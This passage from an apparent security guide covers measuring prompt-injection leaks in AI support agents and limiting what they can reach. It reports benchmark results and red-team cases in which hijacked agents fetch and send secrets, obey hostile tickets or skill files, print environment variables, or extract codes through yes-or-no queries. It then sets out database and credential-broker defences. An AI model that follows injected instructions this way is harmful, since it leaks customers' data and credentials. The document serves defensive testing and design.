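Counting reads also warns of leaks that a better attack would cause. *IterInject* (2026) describes an automated attacker that rewrites its instructions after seeing how the agent responds. In its data-theft tests on the model Qwen3.5-27B, unrefined instructions got the agent to fetch the target data in about 16% of cases and to send it in about 6%. With the full method, those figures rose to 62.5% and 60%, so the agent sent the data in almost every case where it fetched it. A team that counted only sends when testing with the unrefined instructions would have missed more than half of the cases in which the agent fetched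 the data.

Tests also differ on whether a failed attempt counts. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the whole malicious task. Other tests count an attempt even if something stops it. If the support agent calls `send_reply` with the token in it and the call is blocked, the token hasn't leaked, but the tester should still record the attempt, because only the block prevented a leak.

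### Scoring the effect

A tester could instead read the transcripts and judge whether a message looked like an attack or whether the model refused it, but either judgement can be wrong. In Okta's tests, one agent posted a Gmail token and then warned its user about it. A judge looking for signs of caution might have given that agent a good mark.

The opposite error is harder to spot because an agent can leak a secret and then write a normal reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition. In most scenarios, an attack won only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. A program checked the action by comparing the agent's tool calls with the target, and a language model graded the reply. The contestants produced 8,648 winning attacks.

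The requirement to hide the action lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the action check about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those passes also satisfied the grader, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more useful for a leak test, because a secret that has left the company has leaked whether or not the agent admits it.

Searching for the fake secret avoids both errors, but the search also has to recognise encoded copies. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of hijacked agent runs with each step labelled, cites a review of 78 papers that calls for replacing yes-or-no string matching with analysis of the whole sequence of steps. Searching every step for the fake secret partly does this, since it shows the secret's route, but it would miss other harms, such as an agent deleting the customer's account without leaking anything.

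### How many runs are enough

Suppose the hosting company plants the fake token in an invented customer's notes and runs 600 attacked tasks. The agent reads the token in 48 runs, a read rate of 8%, and sends it out in 9, a send rate of 1.5%.

Another 600 runs would probably give slightly different numbers, so the company should report a range. The Wilson interval works well for rare events. For *x* leaks in *n* runs, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

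(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 sends in 600 runs, this gives a range of about 0.8% to 2.8%, and for the 48 reads, about 6.1% to 10.4%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when there are no leaks, because it gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the agent never leaks.

No test can prove that an agent never leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 600 runs without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of 0.5%, and a company needs about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. The Wilson interval is a little stricter and requires about 3,840 for the same claim. Rassul and Rashid saw no false alarms in 485 harmless runs and give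 a Wilson upper limit of 0.79% for the false alarm rate, while the 3/*n* rule gives 0.62%.

These ranges assume that the runs are independent, but attacked runs often aren't. The 600 runs might consist of 12 attack wordings with 50 runs each. If all 9 sends came from one wording, that wording worked 18% of the time. An attacker who found it would use it again, so the average of 1.5% would badly understate the danger. The company should publish the rate for each wording next to the total. The interval also applies only to the 12 wordings tested, not to new ones that attackers will think of later.

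### What published tests have found

Two sets of tests from 2024 shaped most of the later work. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, built from 17 tools that users might want and 62 that an attacker might exploit. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the messaging app Slack, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025).

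The original attacks have mostly stopped working. In *IterInject*, InjecAgent's own prompts almost never succeeded on four recent models, while the paper's refined attacks succeeded in 33% to 90% of cases. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested three well-known attack templates on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None succeeded more than 5% of the time, and attacks adapted by hand to each scenario reached only 5.6%. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time, and Anthropic says in its Claude Opus 5 system card (July 2026) that it has retired one for the same reason.

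Both companies now use attacks from later rounds of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competition, collected 272,000 attempts from 464 people against 13 models in the first edition. An independent paper, *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), hid its attacks in skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads to learn how to do a job.

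| Source | Model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Contestants who could see the conversation | 0.5% of attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same | 1.0% of attempts |
| *AgentDyn* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adapted by hand to the scenario | 3.0% |
| *Defenses & Enablers* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | Instructions in skill files | 36.0%, counting attempted actions |
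| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 competition attacks that worked on several models | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, coding with extended thinking | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 competition attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

Attack success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 range from 1% to 36% across tests, so the rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model. An agent is supposed to follow its skill files, which makes a hostile instruction there much harder to recognize than one in a customer's ticket.

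The rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from different tests, so the table also doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe. OpenAI's attack set is larger and includes attacks from a later round. Anthropic's card lists a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's lists 27.0% for the same model. Anthropic tested its own models without its additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Each company is also reporting on its own product, though an outside company supplied the attacks.

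Newer models are usually harder to trick than older ones from the same company, but not always. *INFUSE* (2026), another independent benchmark, found that attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the older and much smaller GPT-5-Nano, as judged by a language model.

The competition scenarios mix data theft with deleted files, compromised systems and unwanted payments, so none of these figures is a leak rate for secrets. The hosting company can use the figures to choose a model, but it still has to measure how often its own agent, with its own tools, gives away a token.

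### Passwords and other private data

Models seem to guard passwords more carefully than other private data, although the best evidence is old. Alizadeh and colleagues gave six models 16 tasks to do for a fictional bank customer. They hid an instruction in the data for the agent to email the attacker something it had seen while working.

Five of the six models never complied when the instruction asked only for the password. When the instruction asked for other personal data but not the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time. Some models sent the attacker the customer's balance and address but refused to send the password in the same run.

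The models were less cautious when the request asked for other items along with the password. With one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 3 of the 16 tasks and Llama-4 in 2. With two, four of the six models leaked it at least once. The samples are small, so even a model that leaked nothing in 16 tasks could have a true leak rate of about 17%. The paper dates from June 2025, so none of the models it tested is current.

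Alizadeh and colleagues noticed that the models were especially cautious around the word "password", and suspect that safety training is the cause. If so, a fake secret labelled "password" mainly tests whether the model recognises the label. The real token in row 4417 may have no label, so a tester should plant some fake secrets with an obvious label and some without.

### What a low rate leaves open

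A fixed set of attacks tests an agent only against those attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that older attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, but that adaptive attacks, which learn from failure, succeeded again that autumn. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, with various defences. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

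An attack's success depends on its goal as well as its wording. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Task, Off Track* that many tests ask the model to drop its task and do something unrelated, which is easy to recognise as an attack. They tried goals close to the user's request, such as an accurate workshop announcement that also includes the organiser's private phone number. With three tries per task, these attacks succeeded more often than the unrelated ones on all seven models. On tasks without tools, Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is specially trained against prompt injection, followed 3.2% of the unrelated attacks and 18.4% of the harmful ones that stayed close to the task. Tests of a support agent should therefore include instructions that ask for the token as part of a normal-looking answer about the bill.

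An automated attacker's failure to find better attacks is weak evidence that an agent is secure. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to resist injection, reports that its automated attacker made no progress against most of the models and defences it tried. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, because the attacker had no successes to learn from. A stronger attacker might have succeeded. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

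The attacker's persistence also matters. In the competition, each model's total of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so contestants didn't run out of ideas even against the strongest models. But successes tend to cluster in certain scenarios, as they did in Anthropic's coding test. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable at the 0.56% rate, 200 attempts each would have broken about 27 of the 40, but the attacker broke only 13. No attack succeeded in the other 27, but by the 3/*n* rule, the success rate in any one of them could still be as high as 1.5%.

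Anthropic's strongest safeguards did better in a test of Claude Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent, where professional testers' attacks failed in all 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the attackers' true success rate would be below about 0.23%. If attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 129 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 2.3%.

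Anthropic argues, fairly, that its tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the target and risk detection each time they try. But some attackers can build a simulation to practise on. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a close simulation of the agent behind it. After refining its attacks on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. An attacker who practised on a copy of the support agent in this way might need to send the company only one ticket.

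## Limiting the rows and fields a tool may return

The hosting company should plan for its model eventually following instructions in a hostile ticket. Even then, the company can limit what the model is able to fetch, which is a good safeguard because the model can't reveal a token in a reply if the token never enters its context.

Suppose the company keeps its customer records in one table, `customers`, with 100,000 rows and 20 columns, or two million values. Fifteen columns hold ordinary data, such as the customer number, name, plan and latest bill. Four are meant to hold secrets: a password hash, a password-reset code, a key to the customer's backups and a token for charging the customer's card. The last column, `notes`, holds whatever employees type, and someone once pasted customer 4417's API token there. The database is PostgreSQL, the open-source system that Supabase is built on.

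### Any query, from an administrator's account

The quickest tool to build takes one argument, a string of SQL (the language of database queries), and runs it. The developer doesn't have to predict what the agent will need, and can use an administrator's login that already exists. To find out about the bill, the model might write:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_no = 4417;
```

The asterisk means "every column", so the result includes the notes and the token in them. If the model leaves out the `WHERE` clause, which picks the row, the query returns all two million values. The model could also read or delete any other table.

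Permissions inside the database wouldn't help. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, superusers (its administrator accounts) can access everything, whatever privileges the owner has set. The manual compares them to root, the account with full access to a Unix system, and advises against working as one unless absolutely necessary.

### A restricted account

The first improvement is to give the agent an account of its own, which PostgreSQL calls a role:

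```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO support_agent;
```

This role can read `customers` but can't change it, and it can't read the company's other tables unless someone has accidentally made them too widely accessible. A role also has the privileges of any group it belongs to and any that an owner has granted to `PUBLIC`, which covers all present and future roles. It is worth checking an old database for such grants before trusting a new role.

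The agent can still read all two million values in `customers`, though, and a read-only mode wouldn't lower that number. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that a read-only transaction forbids, which include `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `DROP` but not `SELECT`, the command that reads data.

Read-only mode closes the outgoing channel of the Supabase attack, but Willison (2025) still calls the risk of a read-only connection "enormous". For example, the support agent could still send the token out through `send_reply` even if the database refused every write. The mode also applies to only one transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as a unit) at a time. If the model writes its own SQL, withholding write privileges from the role is safer, because that restriction holds in every transaction.

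### Leaving out the secret columns

A view is a stored query that people can use as if it were a table. The developer can take away the role's access to `customers` and offer it a view without the five risky columns:

```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON customers FROM support_agent;

CREATE VIEW support_customers AS
  SELECT customer_no, name, plan, latest_bill  -- and eleven more
  FROM customers;

GRANT SELECT ON support_customers TO support_agent;
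```

The agent can now read 1.5 million values, and customer 4417's token is not among them. The role needs no privilege on the table itself. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* explains that the database checks whether the role may use the view, then whether the view's owner may access the table behind it.

Column-level grants expose the same 1.5 million values without a view:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (customer_no, name, plan, latest_bill)  -- and eleven more
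  ON customers TO support_agent;
```

In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a user called Alice may read every column of a password table except the hashes. Her query for the whole table fails with "permission denied", but she can read the permitted columns by naming them. An agent that writes `SELECT *` will get the same error, and a developer in a hurry may get rid of it by granting access to the whole table. The view avoids this error because `SELECT *` on it returns its fifteen columns.

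To keep a role from reading a column such as `notes` in PostgreSQL, a developer has to grant read access only to the other columns, not to the whole table. Revoking access to `notes` after granting the whole table has no effect, because PostgreSQL allows a read if the role holds the privilege on either the column or the table, and revoking the column privilege leaves the table's grant in place.

Both methods are field allowlists, so they withhold any field the developer hasn't named. If a colleague later adds a `recovery_phrase` column, the agent won't see it. With a grant on the whole table, the agent could read the new column immediately.

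Views are less dependable at hiding rows. Suppose the view also filtered out customers who are in a legal dispute with the company. PostgreSQL rearranges queries for speed, so it may run a function in the user's query before it applies the view's filter, and the function then receives the hidden rows. Banning users from writing functions isn't enough, because most built-in type-conversion functions include their input in their error messages. An option called `security_barrier` makes the filter run first, but it can slow queries badly, so it is off by default. Even with the option on, someone who can time queries or inspect the database's plan for them may learn something about the hidden rows. PostgreSQL's manual says that if this is a concern, it is "probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all."

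### One row at a time

An agent that is helping one customer has no need for the other 99,999. Row-level security attaches a condition to the table, and PostgreSQL tests each row against it before nearly anything in the user's query can touch that row:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_row ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_no = current_setting('app.customer_no')::int);
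```

The company's software sets `app.customer_no` from the customer's login when the session starts. If the role can read the whole table, the policy cuts two million values to 20. Row-level security doesn't limit columns, so those 20 include `notes`, and customer 4417's token would still enter the context. Adding the column grants cuts the total to 15 and removes the token.

If the developer adds the view instead, and the same person owns both the view and the table, the view returns all 100,000 rows. An ordinary view reads the table with the view owner's rights, and a table's owner normally bypasses row-level security. The developer can declare it a "security invoker" view, which makes PostgreSQL check the table against the rights of whoever runs the query. `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` applies the policies to the table's owner too. Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always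 skip the policies. Anyone testing a policy should therefore log in as `support_agent`, since an administrator's account will return every row whether or not the policy works.

PostgreSQL safely returns no rows if row-level security is on and no policy exists. Ordinary policies combine with OR, so a row is visible if it passes any one of them. If a colleague building a dashboard later adds a policy that lets every role read every row, `own_row` no longer limits what anyone can read, even though it hasn't changed. A restrictive policy prevents this because every row must pass it, whatever the other policies allow.

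Policies that consult a second table, such as a list of which customers each employee looks after, need more care. PostgreSQL's manual describes a timing problem with these policies. If a user queries a row just as an administrator removes their access and then changes the row, the user may see the new contents because the policy checked the old permission.

The policy also has a more basic weakness if the model still writes its own SQL, because any role can change a custom setting such as `app.customer_no`. A hijacked agent could change 4417 to 4418 and read the next customer's row. PostgreSQL's examples compare each row with `current_user`, the account running the query, which is much harder to fake. But a hosting company is unlikely to create a database account for each of its 100,000 customers. For `own_row` to keep the agent out of other customers' rows, the company's software has to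 write the SQL and let the model supply only values.

### A fixed lookup

In the narrowest design, the developer writes the query in advance. The model chooses a customer number, and the tool returns four named fields from at most one row:

```sql
SELECT plan, latest_bill, previous_bill, change_reason
FROM customers
WHERE customer_no = $1    -- written by the model
  AND customer_no = $2;   -- taken from the session
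```

The software fills in `$1` and `$2` as parameters, the usual defence against SQL injection. The matching tool definition, in the format that MCP uses, is:

```json
{
  "name": "lookup_record",
  "description": "Billing summary for one customer",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_no": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_no"],
    "additionalProperties": false
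  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "plan": { "enum": ["basic", "plus", "business"] },
      "latest_bill": { "type": "number" },
      "previous_bill": { "type": "number" },
      "change_reason": {
        "enum": ["plan_change", "extra_usage", "price_rise",
                 "discount_ended", "none"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["plan", "latest_bill", "previous_bill", "change_reason"],
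    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The definition doesn't enforce itself. The software has to compare each call and each result with it, and reject anything that doesn't fit.

In the query, the number in `$1` identifies the record the model is requesting, but it isn't evidence of who is asking, because an attacker's ticket may cause the model to write any number. The number in `$2` comes from the login, which the model can't edit. If the two numbers differ, the query returns nothing. Without the condition on `$2`, a hijacked agent could go through every customer number and collect 400,000 values, four at a time.

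Failing to check whether a user may access a requested record is a well-known mistake in web development. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls it "broken object level authorization" and puts it first on its 2023 list of the main risks to APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from each other. WSO2's *OWASP API Security Top 10* pairs this risk with coding rules for checking access to each object. An agent makes the mistake easier to exploit because an attacker can ask for someone else's record in plain English.

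The session identifies the customer only as reliably as the login behind it. If tickets can arrive by email, the sender's address is very weak evidence of who sent them, so the tool should return nothing until the customer has signed in.

When an employee asks the agent to answer a ticket, the session belongs to the employee, who may be allowed to see thousands of customers' records. If the agent follows hostile text in the ticket, it does so with the employee's rights, which is the confused deputy problem again. The software can limit this by taking `$2` from the open ticket rather than from everything the employee may see. If the employee asks only for a summary of the week's tickets, the agent doesn't need `lookup_record`, and the software can leave it out of the tool list.

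The four fields also contain no free text. Two are numbers, and the other two take their values from short fixed lists. Nobody can paste a password into `latest_bill`, and a customer can't hide instructions there, as they could in a name or company field. An allowlist of field names alone prevents neither, because a field may contain something other than what its name suggests.

| Design | Rows within reach | Columns | Values within reach | Includes 4417's token? |
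|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any SQL, administrator's account | 100,000 | 20 | 2,000,000, plus every other table | Yes |
| Any SQL, restricted account | 100,000 | 20 | 2,000,000 | Yes |
| Any SQL on the view | 100,000 | 15 | 1,500,000 | No |
| Any SQL with column grants | 100,000 | 15 | 1,500,000 | No |
| Row-level security alone, fixed session value | 1 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Row-level security and column grants, fixed session value | 1 | 15 | 15 | No |
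| Fixed lookup, customer number unchecked | 100,000, one per call | 4 | 400,000 | No |
| Fixed lookup, checked against the session | 1 | 4 | 4 | No |

Counting exposed values is a crude way to measure risk, because one card token matters more than a thousand plan names, but it does separate two kinds of failure. Row-level security alone exposes very few values, one of which is the token. The view exposes no credentials, but it does expose a vast amount of personal data. Alizadeh and colleagues found that models which withheld a password often disclosed other personal data, so a company shouldn't rely on the view alone.

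Using the controls together can also protect data when one of them fails. If a programming error in the fixed lookup let the model add its own SQL, column grants on `support_agent` would still keep the database from returning `notes`.

### Allowlists and redaction

Companies that already have a tool that returns whole rows may prefer to keep it and filter its output. Redaction software searches each result for anything that looks like a secret and replaces it with a marker such as "[removed]". The software needs no list of fields and works with any tool.

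It also has to recognise the secret, which the scanners in Apiiro's search often failed to do. An employee may have noted that a customer's login is their dog's name followed by the year they joined. No pattern matches that note, which doesn't contain the password itself.

Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 notes contain a credential and the company's filter catches 95% of those 500. The other 25 pass through, and the company doesn't know which ones they are. The allowlist withholds all 500 without detecting the credentials in them.

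Logs and error messages are especially hard to limit because they repeat whatever a program was handling when it failed. If the program tries to convert a password to a number, PostgreSQL's error message may quote the password. A tool that passes database errors to the model would then leak a value that its normal results never contain. The tool should send the model a fixed message ("lookup failed") and keep the details in a log that the agent can't read.

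A query can also reveal a secret without returning it. If the model can write SQL that mentions the password-reset code, it can test whether customer 4417's code is above 500,000. The query returns one row or none, so a filter has nothing to redact. Twenty such queries, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find any six-digit code, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A column grant that excludes the code prevents this, because PostgreSQL lets a role use a column in a condition only if the role may read it.

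OWASP's guidance favors the allowlist. The third item on its 2023 list, *Broken Object Property Level Authorization*, covers APIs that return more of a record than the user should see. OWASP tells developers to choose which properties to return and to avoid generic functions such as `to_json()`, which convert a whole object into text. It also recommends checking each response against a schema as an extra layer, which is the purpose of `outputSchema` in the lookup tool.

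According to *API 03:2023*, a summary of the same risk, the leak usually happens because the API sends complete records and relies on the app to hide the parts that the user shouldn't see. An attacker can call the API directly and read everything. A company repeats this design if its tool returns whole rows and its instructions tell the model never to mention the notes. Only the model then keeps the notes from the attacker, who is trying to trick it.

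The same OWASP entry also covers writing to fields. ThreatX's *Broken Object Property Level Authorization* (2023) explains that OWASP merged two older entries, one about exposing too many properties and one, "mass assignment", about letting a client set properties it shouldn't. A tool that updates customer records also needs an allowlist of the fields an agent may change. If the tool accepts any field, a customer who asks for a new phone number might also persuade the model to change their plan or the email address that receives password resets.

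Redaction is still useful where the task needs free text that can't be turned into fields. The agent has to read the ticket, and customers do paste their own passwords into tickets. The filter has to run before the text reaches the model, because filtering only the final reply leaves the password in the context and, if the model runs elsewhere, sends it to the provider. Technical support may also need server logs, but the tool can often extract the time and the error code and return only those.

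### Row limits, joins and repeated queries

Some tools have to return lists, such as an employee's customers with unpaid bills, which could be a few rows or thousands. WSO2's guide places list limits and pagination (returning results a page at a time) under OWASP's "unrestricted resource consumption", which concerns overloaded servers. For an agent, the same limits also reduce how much an attacker can steal through one hijacked call.

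The tool should apply the row limit itself, because a model that writes its own `LIMIT` clause can also leave it out. If the model writes the SQL, the tool also needs a cap on the size of the result, because SQL has functions that combine many rows into one long value.

A limit per call only slows an attacker. With 100 rows per call, an agent can read the whole table in 1,000 calls, which software can make in minutes. A daily limit on the number of different customers is more useful. An employee who handles 40 tickets a day might get a limit of 60 customers, not counting repeat lookups. A hijacked session could then collect at most 240 values a day through `lookup_record`, and would need about four and a half years to read the whole table.

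The allowance has to belong to the employee's account, because an attacker could reset a per-session allowance by triggering a new session. The software should also add up lookups across the company, because an attacker who can reach 50 employees' agents has 50 allowances.

Joins, which combine tables in one query, can expose data that the permitted columns leave out. The fifteen permitted columns include the customer number, and another table may list API tokens by customer number. If the agent's role can read both tables, one query can return each customer's name and token. The developer has to check what the role can read across the whole database, not just the table the tool was built for. Joins can also multiply the rows returned. If a query joins customers to invoices, a customer with 500 invoices becomes 500 rows, each repeating the customer's details.

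A fixed query can safely contain a join if it returns only the field the task needs. For example, `change_reason` might come from a separate billing table. The developer can join the two tables in the query, and the model receives only the one-word reason.

### What Supabase tried

Most of these controls would have been unwelcome in Supabase's MCP server, the product that General Analysis attacked, because Supabase built it for developers who want to explore a database freely. Supabase first tried to make the model more careful. It tested the warnings it placed around query results on less capable models, which are easier to trick, and experimented with using language models as classifiers to flag dangerous content.

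Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". It published no success rates, so we can't tell how much the warnings and classifiers helped, but the conclusion fits David C's argument that marking text as data creates no enforced boundary. A classifier has the same weakness as redaction, since it must recognise an attack that someone may have worded specifically to get past it.

Supabase added limits that don't depend on the model. A developer can put the agent in read-only mode, confine it to one project, and switch off groups of tools. These limits reduce the damage but are coarse. An agent confined to one project can still read every column of every table that its account can access there. In September 2025 Supabase said it was working on access tokens with permissions for individual tools and data, and on a version that would reuse the row-level rules customers had already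 written.

Supabase's main advice was to "never connect AI agents directly to production data", the live data that the business runs on. It recommends connecting the agent to a development database, a staging database (a copy of the live system used for testing) or an anonymised dataset.

For a developer fixing a bug, this is good advice and has few drawbacks, provided the other database holds different data. Companies often fill a staging database by copying the live one. An agent connected to that copy can still leak every token in it, even though it can't damage the live records.

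The support agent can't follow the advice, because a customer who asks about a bill needs the real figure. Supabase allows an exception for platforms with "extremely strict controls", and the fixed lookup is a reasonable example of such a control. For companies that run their own model, Supabase also suggests CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), a design with two models. One plans the work and directs the tools, while the other reads untrusted data and has no part in those decisions. This makes it harder for an attacker to use a ticket to control what the agent looks up. CaMeL doesn't determine which columns a lookup should return, so the company would still need an allowlist.

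### Questions the tool can't answer

The fixed lookup can answer little beyond why a bill changed. A customer who asks when their plan renews will get no answer, although the date is in the table and harmless to share. An agent with free-form SQL would find it in seconds. Companies notice this limitation immediately, whereas the theft that the narrow tool guards against may never happen.

The developer can also see which questions the limit keeps the agent from answering, because the software can log each one that the agent passes to a human. If 30 customers a week ask about renewal dates, the developer adds `renews_on` to the list, and the tool returns five values. If two customers a year ask for the name of their first account manager, a human can look it up. Starting with few fields and adding more is safer than starting with many and removing some, because people complain when a field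 is missing but not when the tool returns an unnecessary one, at least until someone steals the data in it.

A reviewed query is better for a question that comes up repeatedly but needs more than one row. Suppose that every month the finance team wants the average bill increase for each plan. Someone who knows the data writes the query, a colleague checks what it returns, and the agent gets a tool that runs it with the month as its only argument. The tool returns three rows of averages. Reviewing the whole query once is a much better use of a person's attention than approving each call.

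A masked copy of the database is the better choice when nobody can list the queries beforehand. An analyst investigating why customers leave, for example, may try fifty queries in an afternoon, each prompted by the last. To make the copy, the company deletes the secret columns and replaces names, email addresses and customer numbers with invented ones. If each real customer number always becomes the same invented number, joins still work, and the analyst's agent can write any SQL it needs.

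The company should delete `notes` from the copy, because masking free text requires recognising what is sensitive in it, which is the same task as redaction. It should also look for combinations of values that identify someone. If only one business customer in a small town has a bill over €10,000, an invented name doesn't conceal much. The copy is also out of date as soon as the company makes it. That matters little for a study of the past year, but it means the copy can't be used to answer a customer asking about this morning's payment.

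## Keeping credentials from the model and restricting where data can go

A fixed lookup protects the secrets in the customer table, but the support agent's tools need their own secrets. Suppose the hosting company lets the agent refund overcharged customers. The refunds go through a payment company, which accepts requests only if they include the hosting company's API key. Anyone who obtains that key can issue refunds.

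### A key within the agent's reach

The crudest method is to write the key into the agent's instructions, which the software sends to the model's provider with every request. A more common method is to put the key in an environment variable on the machine where the agent runs commands. When customer 4417 reports a €12 overcharge, the refund goes like this:

1. The model writes a command that calls the payment API. In place of the key, it writes the variable's name, `PAYMENT_KEY`.
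2. The machine replaces the name with the real key and sends the request.
3. The payment company makes the refund, and the confirmation enters the model's context.

The key is absent from the model's context only because the agent hasn't run a command that prints it. NordLayer's coding assistant printed its environment variables with such a command, and a hostile ticket could contain an instruction to run one. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that agents in most production deployments still carry their own tokens.

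### The same refund through a broker

A credential broker keeps the key somewhere that the agent's commands can't reach.

1. The model calls a tool named `refund` with an invoice number and an amount.
2. The broker looks up the invoice. It checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, that the amount matches a recorded overcharge, and that nobody has refunded it already.
3. The broker adds the key to the request and sends it to the payment company.
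4. The broker returns "refunded €12" to the model and discards the rest of the response.

Discarding the rest also keeps out any error message that quotes the key.

Anthropic's *Secure deployment* recommends keeping credentials outside the agent's environment and describes two ways to do it. One is a custom tool, like `refund`. The other is a proxy, a program that relays the agent's web traffic and adds the key. A proxy works with any web service, but most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request to add the key, then encrypt it again. The agent's machine must also trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs ignore proxy settings. The custom tool is better for refunds because it can check what a request would do as well as where it is going.

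Some command-line programs read a key from an environment variable, so vendors now supply a fake one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a system in which a developer registers a key together with the domains that may receive it. The agent's sandbox (the isolated environment where its commands run) contains only a placeholder, so the model gets the placeholder if it prints the variable. OpenAI has a similar system, in which a proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret only in requests to approved hosts. A request to an attacker's server would therefore contain only the placeholder. Neither company's API returns a stored secret, even to the developer who stored it; Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* calls such fields "write-only". Docker's *Manage credentials* describes another method for some coding agents, in which the user signs in outside the sandbox and the token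 never enters it.

MCP guarantees much less. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification makes authorization optional. It includes an authorization procedure for servers that agents reach over the web, but servers that run on the user's own machine are meant to take credentials from the environment. An agent that can run commands under the same account may be able to read those credentials too.

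### Tokens that expire

A stolen key that doesn't expire works until somebody revokes it. METR's attacker used one for three weeks, taking roughly $1,200 worth of model access an hour. If the key had expired after an hour, the theft would have been very small, provided the attacker couldn't get another. But the attacker could log in to the server, and would have kept getting new keys if the server fetched its own replacements. The long-lived secret used to renew keys therefore has to stay outside the agent's machine. Anthropic's vaults can store that secret and renew the keys.

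A token can also be narrow. The ideal one for the support agent would permit refunds but not payments, cap them at €50, and expire when the ticket closes. If the payment company doesn't offer such tokens, the broker has to enforce the limits itself.

The newest MCP revision limits where a token works (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must check that each token it receives was issued for it. Otherwise, a malicious calendar server could take a token it received and try it on a payments server.

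MCP also forbids servers from passing the agent's token to other services. According to *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, the specification doesn't define how a server should get access to those services on the user's behalf, so companies devise their own methods. One shortcut is to use a single powerful account for all users, which recreates the `service_role` problem from the Supabase attack.

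### Misusing the broker

An attacker who controls the agent may not need the key. A malicious ticket could cause the agent to request a refund for a correct bill, and a broker that doesn't check the request would add the real key to it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the broker as the deputy. The checks in step 2 would stop this refund, but a proxy that adds the key to every request to the payment company's domain would let it through.

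The same weakness can leak data. Suppose the proxy attaches the agent's GitHub token, meant for reporting bugs, to any request to GitHub. Injected instructions could make the agent post a customer's records in a public project, and the proxy would authenticate the post. Anthropic warns developers that an agent with permissive credentials for an approved domain may be able to send data out through that domain.

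The broker is still worth having because, without the key, the attacker can act only through the agent and within the broker's limits. The broker can also log every request.

### Destinations and arguments

Anthropic describes a container whose only network connection is to a proxy, which forwards traffic only to listed domains. This blocks the simplest thefts, in which the agent sends a secret straight to the attacker's server. But by default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox software accepts the domain name a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so hostile code may be able to disguise its destination. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic gives stronger protection.

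A list of approved domains is also too coarse for sites with many users. GitHub hosts both the company's projects and the attacker's, so approving its domain lets the agent send data to either. A tool that can post only to one named project is much safer.

`send_reply` shouldn't let the model choose the recipient. The software can take the address from the customer's account, so that no ticket can redirect the message. This doesn't help when the attacker is the customer who wrote the ticket, because the reply goes to the attacker anyway. In that case, the protection is that the lookup returns only that customer's four billing values.

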